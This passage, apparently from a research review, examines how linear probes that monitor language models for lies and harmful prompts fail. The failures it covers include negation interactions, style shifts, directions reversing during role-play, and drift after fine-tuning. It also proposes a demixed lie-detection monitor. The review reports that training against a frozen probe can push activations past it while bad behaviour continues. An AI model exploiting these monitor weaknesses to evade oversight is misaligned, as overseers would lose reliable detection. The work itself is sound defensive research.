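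*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) later confirmed the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a dataset with each fact written in all four forms. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, which by the formula for parallelism corresponds to an interaction about 1.6 times as long as the main effect.

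Vicidomini also tried to find the structure without labels for negation. The method took the differences between paired true and false statements, mixing affirmative and negated pairs, and found the direction along which these differences were largest. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Because the interaction had the most variance, the search found it, even though a monitor should avoid that direction. PCA did the same in the four-condition example.

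How much the interaction matters depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Probes at the middle layers worked on both. At layer 7, the interaction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model. Moving a monitor's probe a few layers later could therefore remove the problem without demixing.

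The general direction also has limits. Poulis and colleagues found that adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the truth direction for simple facts almost orthogonal to the original one. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that require counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

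Separating truth from negation also did little for more varied lies. Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe that first projects activations onto a truth direction and a negation direction. Its mean AUROC across their four collections of lies was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression. Negation probably didn't cause these failures, so separating it out wouldn't fix them.

### Would more varied training data be enough?

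A simpler explanation for poor transfer is that the training data were too narrow. If so, developers could make the data more varied and let ordinary training find the right direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain text but did much worse when the style changed, for example to pirate speech, slang or poetry. Across eight styles, the mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the largest one. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983 for the two models. The larger model's weakness therefore came from the training data, not its size. Training on four styles also helped with four different ones, which suggests that the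 styles moved the activations in similar directions.

Kumar also tested four hypotheses about how the models represent deception:

- **A single direction.** One direction would then detect every kind of deception. Kumar rejects this because probes transferred poorly between datasets, even after allowing for differences in the best layer, and because the first principal component alone gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80.
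- **A subspace of several dimensions.** The results are mixed. No number of components stood out from what shuffled labels would produce, but probes on five or more components recovered the signal.
- **A cone.** Deceptive activations would be positive combinations of several directions, so that reversing a direction would not simply turn deception into honesty.
- **Uncertainty about the next token.** The probe might only be detecting that lying makes the model less certain. Kumar rejects this, since probe scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with the model's uncertainty, and removing the shared part lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

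The result for the first principal component is weaker evidence than it seems, because the direction with the most variance need not be the best one for detecting deception. A linear probe on five components also uses a single direction in the full activation space, a weighted sum of the five. Different kinds of deception may well require different directions, but the evidence for that is the poor transfer between datasets.

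Adding pirate speech to both classes stops the probe from using style, but it doesn't fix a problem with the labels. Kumar produced honest and deceptive answers with different system prompts, so the probe could still have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than lying itself, a form of the aliasing described earlier. In the main dataset, the model may have answered correctly in 29 to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive.

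The evidence is less clear for new kinds of lies. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. But the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probe described earlier, which was trained on all the datasets, also detected sycophantic lies. A shared direction therefore exists, but training on the narrower datasets didn't find it. The combined probe's training data included every kind of lie in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would detect a kind missing from training.

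Azizian and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that mixtures of probes and tasks did not solve the transfer problem, probably because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. Another approach is to replace the single probe with probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that this gives an average improvement of 20% across ten scenarios, but it requires developers to know which kinds to expect.

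Ying and colleagues' analysis helps reconcile the two explanations. They first extracted directions that worked on all kinds of truth, then removed four of them and trained a new probe on each kind. Each new probe was still accurate on its own kind, but its accuracy fell towards chance on the others. The activations therefore contain both general and specific directions, and a probe trained on one dataset can use both. Varied data makes the specific directions less useful during training, while subspace selection removes them directly.

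They also found a way to predict which probes transfer. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they computed

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine between the weights did much worse (R² = 0.56). However, one of the two probes needs labels from the new dataset, so the measure can explain a failure but cannot prevent one.

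### What each method needs to know

All of these methods use some information about the nuisance variables, though only some of them need labels.

| Method | What identifies the target | What identifies the nuisance variables |
|---|---|---|
| dPCA | A label for each condition | Labels for each variable, with every combination present |
| *Truth is Universal* | True or false | A label for negation |
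| Dasgupta and colleagues | Edits that change the meaning | Paraphrases, without separate labels |
| Mahadik and Skapars | A choice of honest and deceptive characters, then labelled training data | No labels |
| Yoo and Skapars, with the judge | Labels for role-play | No labels; the judge guesses from examples |
| Yoo and Skapars, greedy search | Labels for role-play and for the new test | No labels; test results show what to drop |
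| Kumar, with added styles | The honest or deceptive instruction | No labels for fitting, but researchers choose which styles to add |

The methods without nuisance labels have an advantage when nobody knows what will change after deployment. Unlike dPCA, they let a judge reject a component that looks like a habit of phrasing, even if no one thought to label that habit.

However, choosing whole components is cruder than fitting a decoder. In the toy example of lying and fiction, PCA on balanced data returns the components (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each component varies as strongly with fiction as with lying, so a judge could reasonably reject both, and keeping only one would not separate the variables. The decoder (1, 2) requires both components in the right proportion.

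## Directions that move during a conversation or after a model update

A decoder that combines its components in the right proportions works only while the activations keep the same layout. Its weights and threshold stay fixed after training, but the activations change during a conversation and whenever the developer updates the model.

### The arithmetic of a fixed probe

Suppose honest and deceptive answers differ by 3 on average along a probe's direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The AUROC is then Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. A threshold 2.33 above the average honest score flags 1% of honest answers and catches 75% of deceptive ones.

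If the difference between the two groups keeps its length but turns by an angle θ, and the honest answers stay where they were, the gap along the fixed direction shrinks to 3 cos θ. The rotating motion signal in the earlier example shrank by the same factor, cos θ.

| Rotation | Gap between average scores | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 61% |
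| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | below 0.01% |

As the direction rotates, recall falls well before AUROC does. A 30° rotation lowers AUROC by less than 0.02 but lowers recall by 14 points. Beyond 90°, the original probe ranks the two groups in reverse order. The groups stay equally far apart at every angle, so a newly trained probe would again reach an AUROC of 0.98.

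A shift that moves both groups' scores equally leaves the AUROC at 0.98, because all pairs keep their order, but it changes the error rates at the old threshold. If every score rises by 1, the threshold catches 95% of deceptive answers but also flags 9.2% of honest ones. If every score falls by 1, it flags only 0.04% of honest answers but catches only 37% of deceptive ones. The probe's weights are still right in both cases, and a new threshold restores the original performance.

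### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for directions that move within a single conversation, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the answer word to separate factual from non-factual answers. To measure how well the probe worked, they subtracted its score for each non-factual answer from its score for the factual answer to the same question, then added up the differences. A negative total means that the probe tends to score non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

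In the simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues, the user says it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. After this request and two examples of reversed answers, a factuality direction fitted without any earlier conversation rated false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics reversed too. The researchers suspected that the factuality direction partly tracked which answer the model is supposed to give, since that is normally the factual one. They therefore refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions. This crossed truth with the instruction to reverse answers, so truth was no longer aliased with the expected answer.

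They then replayed two longer conversations involving other models, as if Gemma had written the replies. In one, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table compares Gemma's own answers with the behaviour of the refitted direction.

| Questions | Earlier conversation | Correct answers without it | Correct answers after it | Refitted direction after it |
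|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

The direction reversed on the topics where Gemma's answers went wrong. A direction fitted without the opposite-day questions behaved similarly in both conversations, so including them in training had made little difference. Separating truth from one nuisance variable therefore did not protect the probe against other changes.

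An example in which activations have three entries shows how this can happen. The first entry tracks whether an answer is true, the second whether it is the answer the model is expected to give, and the third whether it suits the role the model is playing. The table lists the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and the gap that each of three possible probes would find.

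| Setting | True minus false | Probe (1, 3, 2) | Probe (1, 0, 2) | Probe (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (1, 3, 2) | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Opposite day | (1, −3, 2) | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Late in the role-play | (1, −3, −2) | −12 | −3 | 1 |

Training on ordinary questions gives the probe (1, 3, 2), whose predictions reverse on opposite day. Adding opposite-day questions cancels the second entry and gives (1, 0, 2). This probe classifies all opposite-day questions correctly, but its predictions still reverse in the role-play because truth and the role always varied together in the training data. Equal numbers of ordinary and role-play questions would have given (1, 0, 0).

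It is unclear whether Gemma has anything like the first entry. Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on generic questions, so their results don't show whether some other direction could separate true from false answers about chakras both before and after the conversation. If the whole difference between true and false answers had reversed, as it does in a pure interaction, no single linear probe could separate them at both points.

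### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing and that its underlying knowledge need not have changed. Their best evidence is a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. The factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which would not happen if the model's beliefs had changed in a lasting way.

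When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result resembled the replayed version, so it seems to matter little whether the model produced the earlier replies. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations, even a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The scores on chakra questions moved much of the way back, although the average ranking was still wrong. Unexpectedly, the separation on general facts became weaker, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

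The role-play account fits these results well, but it doesn't settle what the direction encodes. The direction may track what the current speaker would accept as true. If so, whether the chakra claims count as lies depends on how lying is defined, as with the flat-earther's answers. But a monitor based on this direction would not warn a developer who wants to know when the model says things it would otherwise recognise as false.

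The evidence also comes from few conversations, and the size of the effect depends on the model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reversed somewhat less strongly, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so Lampinen and colleagues could not test it further. They also note that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

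### Time as a variable, and why it may be the wrong one

dPCA and mTDR both allow a variable's effect to change over time, so they seem suited to this problem. Suppose that the deception signal from the first example turns steadily from 0° to 120° over a conversation. A probe trained on the first turn ends with an AUROC of 0.14. Averaging the signal over all turns gives a direction at 60°, which is never more than 60° away from the signal, so the AUROC stays at or above 0.86. This average is the constant part of the deception effect, which dPCA can separate from the part that changes with time. Training an ordinary probe on equal numbers of examples from every turn finds the same direction.

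Giving deception two axes, as mTDR does, would work better. A monitor that reads both axes and changes their weights from turn to turn could keep the AUROC at 0.98 throughout the conversation. It would need labelled lies from many stages of many conversations, and the signal would have to rotate in a similar way in all of them.

The scripted argument suggests that it doesn't. There, the direction followed the speaker's position, which changed back and forth. The turn number alone isn't enough to tell which side is speaking, so averaging over turns would mix the two sides. The variable to label is the role, but a monitor can't look up the role as it can the turn number. A developer could include many roles in the training data and search for a direction that works in all of them. The resulting probe would be demixed only with respect to roles similar to those in the data.

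Turn number is more useful when all scores drift together. Suppose that lying moves the activation by (3, 0) and that ten turns of conversation move every activation by (1, 2). The drift then raises the false-alarm rate of a probe along (1, 0) from 1% to 9.2%. A decoder at right angles to the drift, (2, −1), keeps the rate at 1% but lowers recall from 75% to 64%. Using the original probe with a separate threshold for each stage of the conversation keeps the rate at 1% without losing any recall. Demixing is therefore worthwhile here only if the monitor can't observe the cause of the drift, such as a gradual change of topic.

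### What updates do to a frozen probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well frozen probes work after routine changes to a model, including quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data. The paper used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a small correction to the existing weights. The correction can stay separate or be merged into the weights. QLoRA learns the correction on top of a quantised model.

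Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties of a prompt: harmful content, high stakes, private information, and whether an alarming request is unsafe or only looks unsafe. Duan completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of one model, property, update, layer and sample of training data. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a failure is a final AUROC below 0.70.

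| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

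Quantisation methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which Duan suggests also preserves most of the activations' layout. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. Merged and separate LoRA corrections gave almost identical results, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the developer runs the model.

The evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. The cells come from only 84 combinations of model, property and update, with 30 cells for each combination from six layers and five training samples. The LoRA results come from three sets of training data per model. Still, the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by sampling, and it appeared in both models.

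The property being probed mattered nearly as much as the update. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for private information but only 7.9% for unsafe requests, even though some of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model refuses. Some fine-tuning also taught the models to remove private information, which may be one reason those probes degraded most.

As in the rotation example, recall could fall a lot while AUROC barely changed. For high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 and median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

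None of the four is a deception probe, and all of them read the end of the prompt, whereas deception probes usually read the response. In a check on 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Deception monitors could therefore be more fragile than the main results suggest.

The information usually survived the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cells.

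### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Measuring recall at 1% false positives requires a threshold set correctly for the updated model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept both the old probes and the old threshold. Their probes detect harmful prompts, and the threshold originally flagged 1% of harmless ones.

Moving a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions caused the largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The share of harmful prompts detected also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, as expected when all scores increase. In the example with unit noise, raising every score by about 1.3 would increase false alarms by the same amount.

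Updating Mistral-7B from one instruction-following version to the next had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes in Shire and Kim's main comparison needed attention, including these two.

False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine cases that started from base models. They at least doubled in only two of the nine other cases, most of which started from instruction-following models, and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the contrast doesn't prove that later updates are safer.

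Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts mostly explained the change in the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim took the old scores and adjusted only these two values to match the new scores. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, while adjusting the mean alone did so in 46. The standard deviation matters because a threshold set for 1% false alarms is far out in the tail of the distribution. For normally distributed scores, a 20% increase in the standard deviation raises false alarms from 1% to 2.6%, even if the mean stays the same.

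Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the base Mistral model on different kinds of data. After 25 steps of safety training on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the average activation for harmless prompts had shifted almost at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of 0.04. But the shift was so large that its component along the probe was still roughly 50 times the size of the one after general instruction training. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times its target after general training. A large shift can therefore ruin a probe's threshold even when it is nearly orthogonal to the probe, much as a strong time signal can contaminate a weak stimulus signal.

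Resetting the threshold corrected the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new 1% threshold, which brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the ones the monitor will see. Resetting the threshold also can't restore detection that the probe has lost through rotation.

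### Realigning the activations

If the signal has rotated, a developer can try to map the new activations back onto the old ones. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map A from the new activations to the old, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test with 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by a lenient criterion, recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Typical recovery for private information and harmful content was at least 92%. For private information, updates had lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the old and new activations for the same prompt.

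It may seem surprising that this works without labels. Let X hold the old activations and X′ the new ones, with one column per prompt. Ridge regression, one of two methods that Shire and Kim later tried, gives

A = X X′ᵀ (X′X′ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The realigned score of a new activation x′ is w·(Ax′), which equals (Aᵀw)·x′. So realignment produces a new linear probe with weights Aᵀw. We would get the same weights by training a regression on the new activations with the old probe's scores as labels.

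Realignment also preserves the old probe's mistakes, so if that probe failed to separate lying from disobedience, the realigned one will too. Realignment uses the same formula as dPCA's regression step, but its target is the whole old activation, with all the variables still mixed. It therefore preserves any demixing done before the update but can't add more.

A realigned probe may still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim found that after realignment with ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they examined, compared with 13 of 27 when the map was restricted to rotations and reflections. One likely reason for the ridge regression result is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the scores of harmless prompts keep their average but only 90% of their standard deviation, a 1% false-alarm rate falls to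 0.5%. Rotations and reflections avoid this problem because they preserve lengths.

### How much of the drift is rotation?

Rotation is only part of the change in the activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small transformers on artificial stories and found that the performance of probes fitted to the earlier models fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, again without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. Six of these cases involved moving a probe between models trained from different random starting points.

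Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took a map that also stretched or skewed the activations, in 16 to 64 dimensions. Maps limited to one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing, so a correction along one or a few directions, such as adding a second axis to a deception probe, would probably not have been enough. Only one of the three cases compared earlier and later versions of the same model, so the proportions recovered may differ for ordinary updates.

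In those cases, the information survived and only its layout changed. Dingeto also found cases where information was lost. When training pulled the activations towards what a second model could reconstruct from a written description of them, newly trained probes failed as well. In another experiment, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model had received extra training to keep certain words linearly readable. After 250 steps of further training without that objective, the AUROC of new probes for one group of words fell from 0.983 to 0.827. By 2,000 steps it was 0.789, close to the 0.770 of a similar model that never had the extra training. Realignment can't help a linear probe if a newly trained one can't find the signal.

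*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a frozen probe can move the model's activations across the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Coordinates relative to anchors

Another approach is to describe each activation in a way that changes less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and replaced each activation x by its angles to the anchors' activations a₁, …, a_k:

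r(x) = (angle(x, a₁), …, angle(x, a_k))

A linear probe then takes these k angles as input. The local version computes the angles from one layer's activations, while the global version computes them from the activations of several layers joined into one long vector.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes to recognise unsafe prompts, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals with LoRA or QLoRA, and then tested the frozen probes again. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses over four updates per model.

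| Model | Standard probe | Local anchors | Global anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

The global version held up far better than a standard probe, but anchors alone don't explain why, since the local version did worse than a standard probe in most of the updates to the larger model. The global probe uses six layers at once, while the other figures are averages over six single-layer probes. Part of its advantage could come from the additional layers, and training a standard probe on all six would be a way to test this.

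A shared rotation of the activations does not explain why the global probes are stable after an update. If an update rotates all activations in the same way, the angles between them stay the same, so a probe that reads angles should be unaffected. But this requires running the anchors through the updated model, and the results in the table use the anchors' original activations. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors, the local probes on the larger model lost 0.067 in the worst case instead of 0.130. The global probes did not improve reliably, and some became worse.

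A probe that uses angles to anchors can also be moved to an entirely different model, because every model produces the same number of angles whatever the length of its activations. On two datasets of unsafe responses, transferred probes kept an average of 85% of the AUROC above chance. But transfer can fail badly. A transferred probe for predicting whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for probes trained on that model.

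Even the most stable anchored probes would need their thresholds checked after an update. Their AUROC fell by as little as 0.001 on average, but Shire and Kim saw false alarms rise fifteenfold when AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Using angles to fixed anchors doesn't prevent this, because a shift common to all activations changes those angles.

### What demixing could add after an update

A demixed decoder fitted before an update has no examples from the updated model, much as the rat experiment was missing some conditions. If the encoder axes for lying and fiction move, the old decoder can start to respond to fiction again, and its AUROC on data without fiction might not reveal the problem. The developer has to run the crossed dataset through the new model and refit the decoder. If the labels describe the model's own answers, someone also has to check them, since the updated model may lie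 on different examples.

When a model update moves the directions, demixed directions and ordinary probes both need refitting, so demixing has no advantage in dealing with that movement. Refitting on crossed data still separates the labelled variables, but demixing already did this before the update.

Demixing could have a further use if successive updates moved the activations in similar directions. A developer with several past versions of a model could then treat the version as a task variable and fit a decoder that ignores it. In Shire and Kim's experiments, training on either of two safety datasets moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, which is weak evidence of such regularity. But both fine-tunes started from the same Mistral model, and one of the datasets contained some of the test prompts. If the aim is only to keep the false-alarm rate steady, resetting the threshold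 is simpler and doesn't depend on the next update resembling the last.

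## Building a demixed monitor and testing whether it helps

Demixing could help with variables that a developer can label and cross before training a monitor. As of early December 2026, however, no published study appears to have used dPCA or targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) as a safety monitor, so the procedure below and the experiment for testing it are both proposals.

Some existing work comes close. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* applied dPCA to vectors from a language model, but the vectors summarised stories that people had told. Yoo and Skapars looked for components that transfer between deception datasets, but didn't use labels to separate the other variables. Long and colleagues ran logistic regression alongside the method from *Truth is Universal*, which separates truth from negation. They used that method mainly to check the regression,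 and negation varied little in their basic task, so the comparison couldn't show what separating the two variables adds.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used the averaging step of dPCA on a model playing a game with 16 rounds and four choices. The paper averaged the activations over all games in which the model made a given choice in a given round, then ran ordinary PCA on the averages. One of the variables was the model's own decision, as it would be in a deception monitor.

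*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applied a form of TDR to small networks trained on the task with moving coloured dots. Over ten training runs, the axes for motion and colour predicted the strength of the evidence fairly well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76) and were nearly orthogonal. But removing any single axis from the activity changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the networks did not depend on any one axis. A monitor can still use such an axis because it only has to read the variable, but a clean axis is weak evidence about what drives a model's behaviour.

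### Choosing and crossing the variables

Suppose a developer wants to detect lies in a model's answers. The design needs at least five variables: whether the model represents a claim as true, whether the model is instructed to be honest or deceptive, whether the answer asserts or denies the claim, the topic, and the turn in the conversation. The first three have two values each, so they form eight combinations.

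| Instruction | The model holds the claim | Answer | Lie? | Occurs if the model always obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be honest | true | asserts it | no | yes |
| be honest | true | denies it | yes | no |
| be honest | false | asserts it | yes | no |
| be honest | false | denies it | no | yes |
| deceive | true | asserts it | no | no |
| deceive | true | denies it | yes | yes |
| deceive | false | asserts it | yes | yes |
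| deceive | false | denies it | no | no |

With five topics, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 conditions. Fifty examples per condition make 2,000 for a single turn. Covering four stages of a conversation takes 8,000, and adding a variable with two values, such as whether the setting is fictional or factual, doubles that to 16,000.

Crossing the variables still leaves all 2,000 answers available for the target, because 1,000 are lies and 1,000 are honest, whatever else varies. At two bytes per entry, 2,000 activations with 4,096 entries each take up only about 16 megabytes per layer. Most of the work is in writing the prompts, finding out what the model believes and checking the labels.

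The instruction should have several wordings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the pair of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore try more instructions before trying more layers.

The rest of the procedure has six steps:

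1. Ask each question several times without any pressure to lie, and keep only the questions that the model answers consistently. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues required the same answer ten times out of ten.
2. Collect answers for all 40 conditions and save the activation at one layer and one position, such as the end of the answer.
3. Average the activations within each condition and split the averages into parts. Four variables give 16 parts, including the overall mean.
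4. Fit the decoder for the part that distinguishes lies from honest answers. Include the scatter of single examples in the fit, and choose the penalty λ by testing on questions left out of it.
5. Keep the decoder axis, not the encoder axis, as the probe's weights.
6. Score a separate set of harmless examples one at a time, and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceed.

In step 3, lying is the interaction between truth and answer. If the developer labels the data by lie and answer instead of truth and answer, lying becomes a main effect, but its decoder stays the same. The developer needs only this decoder and can skip the other 14.

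### Conditions that the model leaves empty

The developer sets the claim, the instruction and the topic, but not the model's answer. If the model always follows the instruction, only four of the eight combinations of claim, instruction and answer occur, and 20 of the 40 conditions are empty. The instruction then fully determines whether the model lies, so the data can't separate the two.

dPCA can't run on such a table. Regression methods such as TDR can handle missing data, as Kobak and colleagues point out, but that doesn't help here. The regression would contain two identical columns, one for lying and one for the instruction, and could not divide the effect between them.

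Kobak and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they had to leave out the pure odours because the rats made almost no mistakes on them. The equivalent for a language model would be to drop the strictest instructions and keep those it sometimes disobeys. The monitor would then have no training examples from the situations in which the model obeys most reliably.

Relying on mistakes can also introduce a hidden variable. In the odour-mixture data, one interaction component followed the pattern expected from the rats' uncertainty about their choices, and it differed between correct and wrong choices before any reward arrived. A model that disobeys may likewise have misread the prompt or been unsure of the answer, in which case the rare conditions would differ from the common ones in confidence as well as obedience.

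Collecting enough rare answers can take a lot of sampling. Filling the 20 empty conditions takes 1,000 disobedient answers. If the model obeys 95% of the time and its disobedience is spread evenly over the conditions, this requires about 20,000 answers. At 99% obedience, it requires 100,000. In practice, some conditions will fill much more slowly than others. Hollinsworth and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used hints to push models away from answers the models believed. They sampled each prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, and got 197 to 601 usable questions per model.

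Prefilling, in which the researcher writes the answer and runs the model over it, is a solution that takes fewer resources. Von Klinski and colleagues used it for their questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly. Between the two possible answers, all three models gave more than 99% of the probability to the false one, as instructed, so true answers would hardly ever have occurred without prefilling.

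When an answer is prefilled, the activations before it depend only on the prompt, so they are identical whether the answer is true or false. Prefilled data can therefore train a monitor that reads activations from the answer or later text, but not one that detects the decision to lie before the model writes anything.

The model's activations may also differ because it didn't generate the inserted words. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answers after an ordinary assistant prompt. The average AUROC of ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.778 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it and 0.676 when both followed the character's prompt. Inserted text alone therefore did not make these probes fail. But the control also made their task easier, because false answers after an assistant prompt are unlikely and disobedient, and a probe could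 have detected either of those properties instead.

If the developer prefills only the empty conditions, half of the lies and half of the honest answers are inserted text, so detecting insertion doesn't help a decoder identify lies. But insertion coincides exactly with disobedience, so the developer can't tell which of the two affected the activations. A better design includes both natural and inserted answers in as many conditions as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues added inserted answers to the model-written parts of their data so that a probe couldn't use the text's origin as a shortcut.

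### Separating the benefit of the data from that of the method

A demixed monitor differs from an ordinary probe in two ways: it has crossed training data and it uses a different fitting method. If it does better, either could be the reason. Training four probes would separate them:

- logistic regression on confounded data
- dPCA on confounded data
- logistic regression on crossed data
- dPCA on crossed data

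All four should train on 2,000 examples. The confounded set would have 100 examples from each of the 20 conditions that occur when the model obeys its instructions, and the crossed set would have 50 from each of the 40 total conditions. On the confounded data, dPCA has to treat lying and instruction as one variable. The most informative test is whether a probe scores lies told under an honest instruction higher than honest answers given under a deceptive one.

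No published experiment makes this comparison. Jayabahu used only logistic regression, with unequal numbers of examples. Von Klinski and colleagues also used only logistic regression, but they came closest to measuring the effect of the data, by adding questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. The amount of data may have changed too, but more examples of the same kind would have been unlikely to reverse the ranking on the formatting test.

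Their results also show why the four probes must read the same position. Moving a truth probe from the last word of each statement to the end-of-turn marker, with the same training statements, raised its AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. If a comparison changed both the position and the method, readers could easily attribute this improvement to dPCA.

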